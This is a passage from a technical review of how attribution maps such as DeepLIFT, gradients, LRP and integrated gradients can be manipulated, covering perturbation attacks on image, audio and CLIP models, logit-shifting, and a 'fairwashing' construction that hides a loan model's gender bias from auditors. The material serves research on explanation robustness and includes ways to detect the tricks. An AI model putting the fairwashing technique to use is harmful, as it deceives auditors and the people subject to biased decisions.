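*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* sets the attacker a harder task, which is to make the altered image produce one particular map. The researchers minimised

L(x′) = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

x′ is the altered image, h is its attribution map, hᵗ is the target map, and g is the list of the classifier's outputs. The first term penalises differences between the map and the target. The second penalises a change in any output, even if the label stays the same, and γ sets the balance between the terms.

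They attacked VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each attribution method. The target was the map of another, randomly chosen photograph. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. For another photograph, they used a picture of a sentence as the target, and the resulting heatmap contained the words of that sentence, which said that the heatmap had been manipulated.

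The altered maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods in the study: gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. Every image kept its label, and the output probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001. A confident classifier's logits can change a lot while its probabilities barely change, so the researchers also held the logits nearly constant in a comparison of four convolutional networks (VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121). The attack on gradient maps worked about equally well on all four, so a shift in the logit can't explain the new maps.

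Two of the six results relate to earlier findings. Integrated gradients was the most resistant method in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, but a longer search with a fixed target still succeeded against it. This study used a version of LRP that passes back mostly positive contributions, and *When Explanations Lie* found that maps of this type hardly respond to the later layers of the network. A map can therefore depend very little on the class and still be easy to change by altering the pixels.

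DeepLIFT was not among the six methods tested. The attack would probably work on it, since its Rescale rule is closely related to gradient × input, integrated gradients and basic LRP, and Ghorbani and colleagues had already altered DeepLIFT maps with simpler objectives. But moving attribution into a chosen region is easier than making the map reproduce a whole picture, and neither study tried to do the latter with DeepLIFT.

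### An attack without the network's weights

Both of these attacks send gradients back through the network, so the attacker needs its weights. An outsider may only be able to submit images to a service and read the predictions and heatmaps that come back. For this situation, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, proposed an attack that takes one step and involves no search. They find the class that the classifier ranks second for the original image and pick another photograph that it assigns to that class with high confidence. They then take the pixels with the highest positive attributions in the second photograph, u, and blend them faintly into the first:

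x′ᵢ = (1 − α)xᵢ + αuᵢ for the selected pixels, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the rest

The idea is that features that support the runner-up class will change the map most. On CIFAR-10, photographs from that class worked at least as well as photographs from any other class.

Pesce and colleagues tested DeepLIFT SHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients on two classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They measured the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new attributions, divided by the sum of the absolute old attributions. Identical maps score 0 per cent. Two independent maps of equally strong Gaussian noise would score about 141 per cent, and two equally strong maps that highlight entirely different pixels would score 200 per cent. A weakness of the measure is that a map that doubled in strength would score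 100 per cent, although its heatmap would look the same after the usual colour scaling.

The table shows results for DeepLIFT SHAP at the weakest, middle and strongest settings, and for Gaussian noise at the matching settings. Changes in confidence are in percentage points.

| Network and setting | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
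| ResNet-18, weakest | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, middle | 78.2% | 69.0% | 5.04 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-18, strongest | 110.6% | 96.4% | 16.76 | 6.92 |
| ViT-B16, weakest | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16, middle | 149.0% | 85.6% | 5.14 | 1.08 |
| ViT-B16, strongest | 188.8% | 122.0% | 12.97 | 2.74 |

Pesce and colleagues write that the attack could produce "dramatically different explanations without changing the predictive probabilities". For ResNet-18, the comparison with the noise baseline doesn't support this claim. When the attack used 5 per cent of the positive pixels or fewer, noise changed the map more at every blending strength. With more pixels, the attack changed the map more than noise did, but never by more than about a quarter. The claim is much better supported for ViT-B16, where the attack changed the map between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much as noise did.

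At the same settings, however, the attack in the table moved the classifier's confidence between two and six times as much as noise did. It also lowered the SSIM between the original and altered images slightly more, though the images stayed very similar. Most of the attack's advantage disappears if we compare the two at an equal change in confidence. On ViT-B16, one of the weaker attacks changed the map by 88.6 per cent and the confidence by 1.44 points, while a stronger dose of noise changed them by 99.3 per cent and 1.42 points. That much noise was probably easier to see, so the attack's real benefit may be that it is fainter. Showing this would take a comparison at equal visibility.

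Pesce and colleagues computed their maps with Captum, so the transformer's DeepLIFT SHAP map, which changed so much, was a mixture of DeepLIFT and gradient attribution. At the setting where that map changed by 88.6 per cent, the gradient map changed by 57.7 per cent and the integrated gradients map by 49.1 per cent. On ResNet-18, at the same setting, the DeepLIFT SHAP map changed the least of the three.

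### Tests on newer networks

In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues found the opposite, with the transformer much harder to manipulate than the convolutional network. They had full access to the weights and searched for the largest change in the map's direction, ignoring its strength. For two maps at an angle θ, their measure is essentially 2·sin(θ/2), which is 0 for identical maps and 1.41 for maps at right angles. With ordinary training, the average was 0.61 (about 36 degrees) for ResNet-50 and 0.11 (about 6 degrees) for ViT-B/16, so the attack on the transformer largely failed. They tested six gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, and report that the robustness of different methods was highly correlated.

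This doesn't show that transformers are safe. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and the transformer reached only 67 per cent accuracy. It used ReLU instead of GELU, to allow a comparison of activation functions. The permitted change to the image was tiny, about 0.3 per cent of a standard deviation per value if spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A short search can miss the worst case, so 0.11 is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The study by Pesce and colleagues differed on nearly all these points, and the two studies together don't settle which type of network is easier to manipulate.

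An experiment with sound suggests that the type of network may be a poor guide to how easily its explanations can be manipulated. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated music, which classify recordings from spectrograms, images of their frequencies over time. They altered 100 recordings, penalising any change loud enough to hear, and tested Grad-CAM and LRP but not DeepLIFT. The maps from both methods shifted while the detectors' classifications stayed the same. The most resistant detector, SpecTTTra, and the most fragile, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, both rely on attention, and the convolutional one came in between. Explanations were easier to manipulate for dense rock and electronic music than for sparse recordings with silences, probably because dense music hides more added noise.

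Attacks on models that combine images and text have had partial success. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Its heatmaps score each image patch by its similarity to a word, so they are not closely related to DeepLIFT maps. The attack makes patches resemble a different word while the image as a whole keeps its label. For example, it can move the heatmap of a bench towards the ground. The label probabilities changed by at most 0.004. Babadi and Karimipour measured the shift by dividing the number of top patches common to the original and attacked maps by the number in either. The results were 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. For sets of equal size, 0.45 means 62 per cent of the top patches stayed in place, and 0.87 means 93 per cent did. The attack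 therefore moved a substantial part of the map on ImageNet but nearly failed on Flickr30k, although Babadi and Karimipour describe the maps as systematically redirected on all three datasets.

How much an attack changes the map also depends on the attribution method. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) introduces a method called SRD and attacks its maps along with those of the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the positive-only version of LRP. SRD's maps stayed closest to the originals by both SSIM and Pearson correlation. The comparison did not include DeepLIFT, and it comes from the paper that introduced SRD, so an independent test would be useful.

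*Rethinking Robustness* argues that such comparisons largely measure how well the network was trained, not the attribution method. It compares eight methods, including DeepLIFT, on a good and a bad network for each of three image datasets. One existing measure compares an image's map with the maps of nearby training images. By that measure, integrated gradients was the least robust method on a CIFAR10 network with 83.9 per cent accuracy but the fourth most robust on one with 56.9 per cent. The paper instead proposes generating similar-looking images whose logit for the predicted class is close to the original's, then averaging the distance between the maps. This measure ranked the methods in the same order for good and bad networks.

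However, the alternative measure has its own bias, because it counts correct changes in DeepLIFT's contributions as instability. In the paper's examples, the logits could differ by as much as 5, and the total of the contributions then has to change by the same amount. The measure also averages over generated images instead of searching for the worst one, so a method with a good score could still be easy to attack.

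## Why small changes to an image can redraw its map

A function of two inputs is enough to show how a map can change completely while the output stays the same. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), the scores from integrated gradients and from DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule also change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the RevealCancel scores only move from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). This toy network illustrates a mechanism, but it isn't evidence of how often large classifiers behave this way.

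### Why a continuous rule can give a discontinuous map

Shrikumar and colleagues presented DeepLIFT as a way to avoid the sudden jumps of the thresholding example, and it does avoid them for a unit with one input. In the max network, the ReLU's total contribution is also continuous, with a value of 0.01 at the first point and 0 at the second. But the 0.01 is the sum of two much larger terms, 1 from x₁ and −0.99 from x₂. Rescale applies the same multiplier to both terms, 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. When the ReLU switches off, x₁ loses its whole score and x₂ regains the amount the ReLU had cancelled. These changes offset each other, so summation-to-delta holds at both points.

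In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove a general result for the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient × input in ReLU networks: a small change to an image can make its map jump. When a ReLU switches on, the size of the jump depends on the contributions that cancel inside the unit, not on how much the image changed. Their proof doesn't cover DeepLIFT in general, but DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as gradient × input when the network has no biases and the reference is zero. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the input of a VGG-16 classifier, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5 per cent, while the maps from other propagation rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent.

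The reference affects how abrupt the change is. If the ReLU's input on the reference, z⁰, is exactly 0, Rescale's multiplier jumps between 0 and 1 as the actual input z changes sign. Otherwise the multiplier changes gradually, though more quickly the closer z⁰ is to 0. With a reference of (0, 0.1), the scores in the max example move from (0.09, 0.81) to (0, 0.9). With (0, 0.01), they move from (0.5, 0.49) to (0, 0.99), so about half of the total still shifts from one input to the other.

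*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) offers a proof that DeepLIFT meets several reliability conditions away from points where units switch on or off. The proof treats the multipliers as constant between such points. Under the Rescale rule, the multipliers are constant only for ReLUs that are on for both the image and the reference, or off for both.

Changing the reference doesn't smooth the change at max-pooling layers, which compute a maximum directly. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the map from every LRP rule they study can jump when a different input becomes the largest, because the largest input receives all the relevance. At an exact tie, they treat the explanation as the whole range between the two maps instead of choosing one. Maps from DeepLIFT implementations that give the whole difference to the largest input can jump in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues listed the treatment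 of max operations as an open question in 2017.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposes measuring continuity by the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of inputs, where R is the map. For the step in the max example, this ratio is about 141 for Rescale and 1.4 for RevealCancel. If the two points move closer together across the diagonal, the Rescale ratio grows without limit. The 2017 paper also uses the maximum of two numbers as its example, though it doesn't test DeepLIFT. Gradient-based scores jumped where the two inputs were equal, while a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions changed smoothly. The same contrast appeared when the researchers slid a handwritten 2 across the input of an MNIST classifier.

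A smooth map can still be a poor one. The maximum of x₁ and x₂ can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the positive-only rule then gives (0.01, 0.99) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. If it is written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the rule gives (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01). The scores are stable in both cases, but which input gets most of the credit depends on how the function is written.

RevealCancel scores barely change in the max example, but they can also jump. One example is ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₃ − x₄), with x₂ = 1, x₃ = 2, x₄ = 1 and a reference of zeros. As x₁ falls past 1, its RevealCancel score drops abruptly from 0.375 to about 0.313, because RevealCancel weights a unit's positive and negative parts differently once they cancel exactly. Its Rescale score drops from 1 to 0.

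It is unclear whether RevealCancel's advantage also holds for photograph classifiers. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked only Rescale maps, and there seems to be no published attack on RevealCancel maps.

### How fast the gradient changes

For smooth networks, calculus gives an estimate of how much a small change δ to the image alters the gradient map. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the logit S. Each entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for pixel i changes as pixel j changes, so

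∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model, H is zero and no change to the image can alter the gradient map. Ghorbani and colleagues then consider a single nonlinearity, S = g(w·x), where w is a list of weights. The gradient for every pixel changes by the same relative amount:

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε gets the largest w·δ by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. Then w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in absolute value, that sum is √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, so the same ε has seven times the effect on the larger image. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps harder to manipulate than ImageNet maps, which fits the argument, although the two experiments also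 used different networks.

The single-unit model shows why many tiny changes can add up, but not why attribution moves to another part of the image. Because every pixel's gradient changes by the same proportion, the map only becomes stronger or weaker. If its values are scaled to add up to 1, as they were in the experiments, it doesn't change at all. Moving attribution takes at least two hidden units with different weights wⱼ. If vⱼ is the weight of unit j in the output, the change in the gradient is

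Hδ = Σⱼ vⱼ · g″(wⱼ·x) · (wⱼ·δ) · wⱼ

A change to the image can now alter one unit's share of the map more than another's.

A second unit also makes it easier to keep the prediction fixed. With one unit, the same change to the image has the largest effect on both the map and the logit. When there are several units whose weight patterns are at right angles, the map changes most along a single pattern, while the logit changes most along a weighted sum of all of them. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a softplus network, and described the directions as orthogonal. This is not very surprising, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle. It is still enough for an attack, because a small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the logit almost unchanged.

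Because H is zero between the kinks of a ReLU network, the estimate applies only to a smooth approximation of such a network.

### Surfaces of equal output

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* analyses an attacker who keeps the logit exactly constant. All images with the same logit form a surface in the space of possible images, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes along the surface only where the surface bends. In the max example, the points with an output of 1 lie on two straight lines that meet in a corner at (1, 1). The step from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) goes round that corner and turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

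The largest principal curvature, λ, is the fastest rate at which the perpendicular direction turns along the surface. For two images p and p₀ on the same surface, the theorem states that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, and d is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface. β is the sharpness of the softplus curve that replaces ReLU, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof first bounds the size of the Hessian using the weights and β. Dividing by the length of the gradient then bounds the curvature, and adding up how much n turns along the path gives the result.

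The theorem has several assumptions:

- The network uses softplus instead of ReLU.
- Both images have exactly the same logit.
- The part of the surface near the image is connected.
- The length of the gradient stays above some positive minimum there. A gradient close to zero could change direction very quickly.

Replacing the ReLU in the max network with softplus rounds off the corner. With β = 10, the gradient moves only from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). The largest curvature is about 7.1 and the path is about 0.014 long, so the theorem bounds the change in n by 0.10, and the actual change is almost as large. With β = 100, the gradient moves from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73). As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the theorem's bound goes to infinity.

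In a deep network, the limit may be far above what an attacker could achieve, because it multiplies the weights of all the layers together. Ghorbani and colleagues sketch a similar bound and warn that such bounds are rarely tight. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that images which look alike have similar maps, since the path between two images along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line.

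A later paper, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), drops the condition that the logit stay constant. It shows that the gradient can change by no more than the largest size of the Hessian times the length of any path between the images. It also derives a version of this bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights. No such result can guarantee that a tiny change to the image has a tiny effect on the map, because even the shortest step across the diagonal turns the gradient of the maximum by 90 degrees.

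Both analyses concern the gradient method. The 2019 paper leaves propagation methods to future work, though its experiments suggest that similar results should hold for them. This is plausible for DeepLIFT because Rescale's multiplier is the average slope of the activation function between z⁰ and z, so the multiplier changes slowly if the slope does. In the softplus version of the maximum, with β = 10 and a reference of zero, the Rescale scores change only from (0.51, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.51), though this one small example doesn't prove that the same holds for deep networks.

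### Is the network or the method at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the gradient map as correct for both images and blame the network instead. Nielsen and colleagues report that the network is at fault as the conclusion of recent research. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* makes a more cautious claim, calling the network's curvature "one important culprit".

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to other methods, using text classifiers. An attack usually has to preserve only the label, and a network can reach the same label through different reasoning. With two classes, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. If the reasoning changed, a faithful map should change too. The one-half figure doesn't apply to an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and some attacks keep every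 output nearly constant. But even identical outputs don't prove that the reasoning stayed the same. In the max example, the output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but it responds to small changes in x₁ at the first point and in x₂ at the second.

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two causes by slightly altering a text classifier's output probabilities instead of its input. The explanations from LIME and two methods of estimating Shapley values barely changed, which they took as a sign that the network was the main source of instability. This is weak evidence about DeepLIFT. The methods they tested use only the network's outputs and combine them through averages or regressions, so small changes in the outputs should have small effects. Gradients and DeepLIFT also depend on slopes or activations inside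 the network, which this test did not alter.

The attribution method also seems to affect how much a map changes. Dombrowski and colleagues added mild noise to the CIFAR10 test images and compared the maps from before and after. The average Pearson correlation was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.44 for gradient × input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for a mostly positive version of LRP. They didn't test DeepLIFT. All five methods were applied to the same ReLU network, so the network can't account for the differences between them. The two most stable methods are of a type that hardly responds to a network's later layers, which may partly explain their stability. The network also affects how stable the maps are, since training it to be smoother raised all five correlations.

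Shapley values avoid that complication. In the max example they equal the RevealCancel scores, so they barely move. With a fixed reference, a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between outputs, so it can't jump if the network's output is continuous. The corner in the function therefore makes a map flip only if the method also depends on slopes. The corner isn't necessarily a defect in the network, since a classifier that recognises a dog from whichever ear is clearer may be working as it should.

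The claim that the map is right at both images is also harder to defend for DeepLIFT than for the gradient, which measures a property of the function the network computes. DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the right total at both images, but the method isn't implementation-invariant, so how it divides that total among the pixels also depends on the choice of rule and how the network is built.

If the map is right for both images, an engineer can use the instability, because a sudden change may reveal that two cues are almost equally strong. The doctor still has a problem, since the map may not hold for a second scan of the same tissue. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that people who encounter unstable explanations may reject them, or even the whole system, as unfair. An attacker can exploit the instability even if the method works correctly. The map of the altered truck photograph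 may accurately describe the network's sensitivity to the cloud, but it will still mislead a viewer who takes it as an explanation of the original photograph.

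## Changing the model's formula without changing its predictions

Someone who controls a classifier can change its attribution maps without altering the images. The earlier minimum-function example relied on DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance. Other changes to a model's formula produce misleading maps even with implementation-invariant methods, because the model's predictions on real images leave much of its formula undetermined.

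### Shifting the pixel values

Software can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Switching between these encodings adds a constant m to every pixel, and a network can absorb it in the biases of its first layer. If the new bias is b′ = b − w·m, then

w·(x + m) + b′ = w·x + b

Every unit in the first layer receives the same total as before, so the rest of the network computes the same output.

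Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two such networks for MNIST, both 98.3 per cent accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a reference of zeros produced different ones. Kindermans and colleagues proposed that attribution methods should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that a shift in the input that doesn't affect the model shouldn't affect the map.

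The experiments didn't include DeepLIFT, but its effect can be worked out from DeepLIFT's rules. For example, a linear unit might have a weight of 2 on every pixel and a reference of zeros in both encodings. In the 0-to-1 encoding, a light grey pixel of 0.8 gets a score of 1.6 and a black pixel gets 0. In the −1-to-0 encoding, the same pixels have values of −0.2 and −1, so they get −0.4 and −2. Most of the attribution has moved to the black background.

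This happens because zero represents black in one encoding and white in the other. If the user shifts the reference along with the images, from 0 to −1, the differences are again 0.8 and 0, and the scores return to 1.6 and 0. The same holds in a deep network, because every hidden unit then has the same activations as before for both the image and the reference, so DeepLIFT's multipliers don't change under either rule.

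Kindermans and colleagues call the changed maps misleading. It seems fairer to say that one map compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one, and that the user may not know which comparison the software made. Users can easily miss this in Captum, because it uses a reference of zeros by default.

The shift can also be a picture. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases, integrated gradients failed even with a uniform black reference, because the pattern was now part of the difference between image and reference. They then calculated a shift that would make gradient × input produce a chosen map R* for one particular digit:

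mᵢ = R*ᵢ / (∂S/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

The chosen map was a hand-drawn cat. The shift was kept small enough that the digit stayed visible, but the cat still appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT with a uniform reference has the same weakness because the pattern enters Δxᵢ directly. Adding the pattern to the reference as well cancels it in Δxᵢ.

This is a fairly weak attack. The pattern has to be in every image that enters the network, where an auditor can look for it. An auditor can also treat the shift as part of the model and compute attributions for the original pixels, so that the added constant cancels out of every difference. Kindermans and colleagues expect people to notice a cat in the map of a digit, but they doubt that anyone would notice a similar manipulation in a model for sound or text.

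### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, even if the amount varies from image to image. Someone can therefore add any function g of the image to all of them:

S′_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x) for every class c

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. Since g is arbitrary, a gradient map of a logit can show almost anything.

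In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. Their g was a multiple of the activations in the top-left position of the last pooling layer. It moved the Grad-CAM maps of the logits to the upper-left corner of the photograph for both the "soccer ball" and "maze" classes, but didn't change the maps of the probabilities. The evidence is a few example images, but the algebra leaves little doubt about the result. Further training wouldn't remove g, because the training loss doesn't depend on it.

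Lerma and Lucas expect the argument to extend to DeepLIFT, though they didn't test it. The extension is straightforward. The new logit is a sum, so the Linear rule passes contributions back through both terms with a multiplier of 1:

C(xᵢ→S′_c) = C(xᵢ→S_c) + C(xᵢ→g)

An uncorrected DeepLIFT map of a logit is therefore open to this manipulation. DeepLIFT's class-mean subtraction cancels it, because C(xᵢ→g) is part of every class's contribution and therefore also part of the mean over the n classes:

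C(xᵢ→S′_c) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(xᵢ→S′ⱼ) = C(xᵢ→S_c) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(xᵢ→Sⱼ)

For example, the pixel that contributed 4, 4 and 1 to three classes had corrected contributions of 1, 1 and −2. If it also contributes 100 to g, the raw contributions become 104, 104 and 101. Their mean is 103, so the corrected contributions are still 1, 1 and −2.

I derived this general cancellation from DeepLIFT's rules rather than taking it from a published experiment. Shrikumar and colleagues showed a closely related result in 2016, that a unit with the same weight for every class gets a score of zero after the correction. The derivation assumes that the attacker adds g and changes nothing else. Rewriting other parts of the network could still change the map.

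Explaining the probability instead of the logit also removes g. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM's map for the probability of class c, before the final ReLU, is

p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (M_c − M_k)

where p_k is the probability of class k and M_k is the map of its logit. Anything common to all the logit maps cancels in the differences. However, the factors multiplying those differences add up to p_c(1 − p_c), which is only about 0.001 when the classifier is 99.9 per cent confident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), also by Lerma and Lucas, generally favours probabilities but warns that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits.

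Gradients are easy to manipulate even without adding a shared function. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid sine wave to the training loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient greatly. For example, if x is one pixel's value, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient with respect to that pixel by up to 10. This would have little effect on DeepLIFT, because its Rescale rule uses the difference in the wave's value between the reference and the image, which is at most 0.002.

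Ordinary networks produce gradient maps with recognisable objects, which is puzzling if the gradient of a logit can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Adding g changes how typical the image seems overall, without favouring any class.

To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on the small photographs of CIFAR100, moving this implicit measure either closer to the real distribution of images or further from it. Gradient maps identified unimportant pixels better when the measure was closer and worse when it was further away. But a network trained only to have small gradients also produced better maps, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause. If the suggestion is right, an uncorrected map of a logit may mix evidence for the class with features that make the image look typical, even when nobody has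 tampered with the model.

### A loan model that hides its bias

Adding g to the logits changes them, so an auditor could detect it by comparing them with the original model's logits. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a manipulation that leaves even the logits unchanged on real data and alters only how the model responds to inputs that never occur. "Fairwashing" means making an unfair model look fair through its explanations.

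In their simplest example, a bank decides on loans using an applicant's gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The original model gives this feature a weight of zero, so its weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0).

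For every real applicant, 0.4 · income − taxes = 0, so the bank can add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights without changing any decision. Adding 1,000 times this vector gives weights of (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The table shows the effect for a woman with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, in scaled units.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's values | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | |
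| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Original DeepLIFT scores | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Manipulated DeepLIFT scores | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Anders and colleagues didn't compute DeepLIFT scores, but in a linear model with a reference of zeros, each score is the weight times the input value, the same as gradient × input. The logit is −0.8 in both models and 0 at the reference, so the scores add up to −0.8 in both, as summation-to-delta requires. Checking the total, as Captum's convergence delta does, therefore can't reveal the manipulation.

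Gender's score stays the same, but its share of the total absolute attribution falls from 90 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. In a chart scaled so that the absolute values add up to 1, which is how Anders and colleagues displayed their results, gender almost disappears. A reader with the raw numbers could add the scores for income and taxes, get 0.1, and see that gender still matters most. That works because income and taxes are obviously related, but nobody knows which pixels in a photograph to add together.

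The choice of reference can also expose the bias. If the reference is a man with the same income and taxes, (1, 1, 0.4), the differences are (−2, 0, 0), and DeepLIFT returns (−1.8, 0, 0) for both models. An average applicant would be a poor reference here, because any difference in income would produce the two large, opposite scores again.

Implementation invariance does not prevent this manipulation, because the axiom applies only to models that agree on every possible input. The two models here agree on every real applicant but not on all other inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a reference of zeros give the same scores as DeepLIFT in this example.

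*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) reports that merging a second network into a text classifier could shift gradient and SmoothGrad attributions to the first word or to common words such as "the". Integrated gradients was the most resistant method, which the paper attributes to implementation invariance. That explanation can hold only if the merged model's outputs also stay close to the original's along the path from the reference to the text.

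The manipulated loan model is easy to detect by testing it on unusual inputs. Raising the recorded taxes by 0.001 while leaving income unchanged lowers the applicant's logit from −0.8 to −1.8, so ordinary rounding errors could reveal the bank's manipulation.

### The same freedom in DNA models

Shrikumar and colleagues described a harmless version of this problem in 2016. DNA models usually represent each position by four numbers, one for each letter. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always add up to 1. Adding 5 to all four weights at a position and subtracting 5 from the bias therefore changes no output, but it raises all four multipliers by 5. Shrikumar and colleagues advised users to shift the weights so that they average zero at each position before running DeepLIFT.

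Ordinary training also leaves this component largely to chance. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) measured the angle between the gradient at each position and the plane on which the four numbers add up to 1. The angle exceeded 30 degrees at about 20 to 40 per cent of positions. On simulated DNA, where the correct patterns were known, subtracting the average gradient at each position made the maps substantially more accurate. The paper tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and two forms of integrated gradients, but not DeepLIFT.

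### The general theorem

Photographs don't obey an equation as simple as the one for taxes, but Anders and colleagues assume that they lie on a smooth, possibly curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. The manifold has d dimensions, far fewer than the D pixel values in an image. The assumption is plausible because most random changes to the pixels turn a photograph into something that no camera would produce. However, real images contain noise, so they can't lie exactly on such a surface.

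The theorem says that for any classifier with logit S and any target map R*, there is another classifier with logit S̃ and map R̃ such that, for every x on the manifold,

S̃(x) = S(x) and (1/D) Σᵢ (R̃ᵢ(x) − R*ᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

The original classifier's gradients must be bounded, and the maps are scaled so that their values lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The proof starts with a small region around one image. In that region, one can choose coordinates so that d of them run along the manifold and the other D − d, called u_k here, measure the distance from it. Every u_k is zero on the manifold. The new classifier is the old one plus

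Σ_k v_k u_k

This sum is also zero on the manifold, so no prediction changes. But its slope in direction k is v_k, which the attacker can set to whatever value produces the target map. The term 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) in the loan model has this form.

A curved manifold needs many such regions. The proof joins them with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere, so the joins don't affect the slopes on the manifold. The new map matches the target exactly in the D − d directions that leave the manifold. The predictions fix the slope in the other d directions, so the map may be wrong there. With values between −0.5 and 0.5, each squared error is at most 1, so the average over all D directions is at most d/D.

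The proof applies these limits to directions along and away from the manifold. Limiting each pixel's value isn't enough, because many small pixel values can add up to a large component in one direction.

The bound is loose enough that even a blank map can satisfy it. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image by a 30-dimensional plane in a space of 784 pixels, which gives d/D ≈ 0.04. If the target is a drawing in which 5 per cent of the pixels have the value 0.5 and the rest are zero, a blank map has a mean squared error of only 0.0125, well within the bound. The construction can match the target more closely than the bound guarantees, because the attacker can enlarge the slopes away from the manifold until they dominate the map, as the factor of 1,000 does in the loan model.

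The theorem covers three methods:

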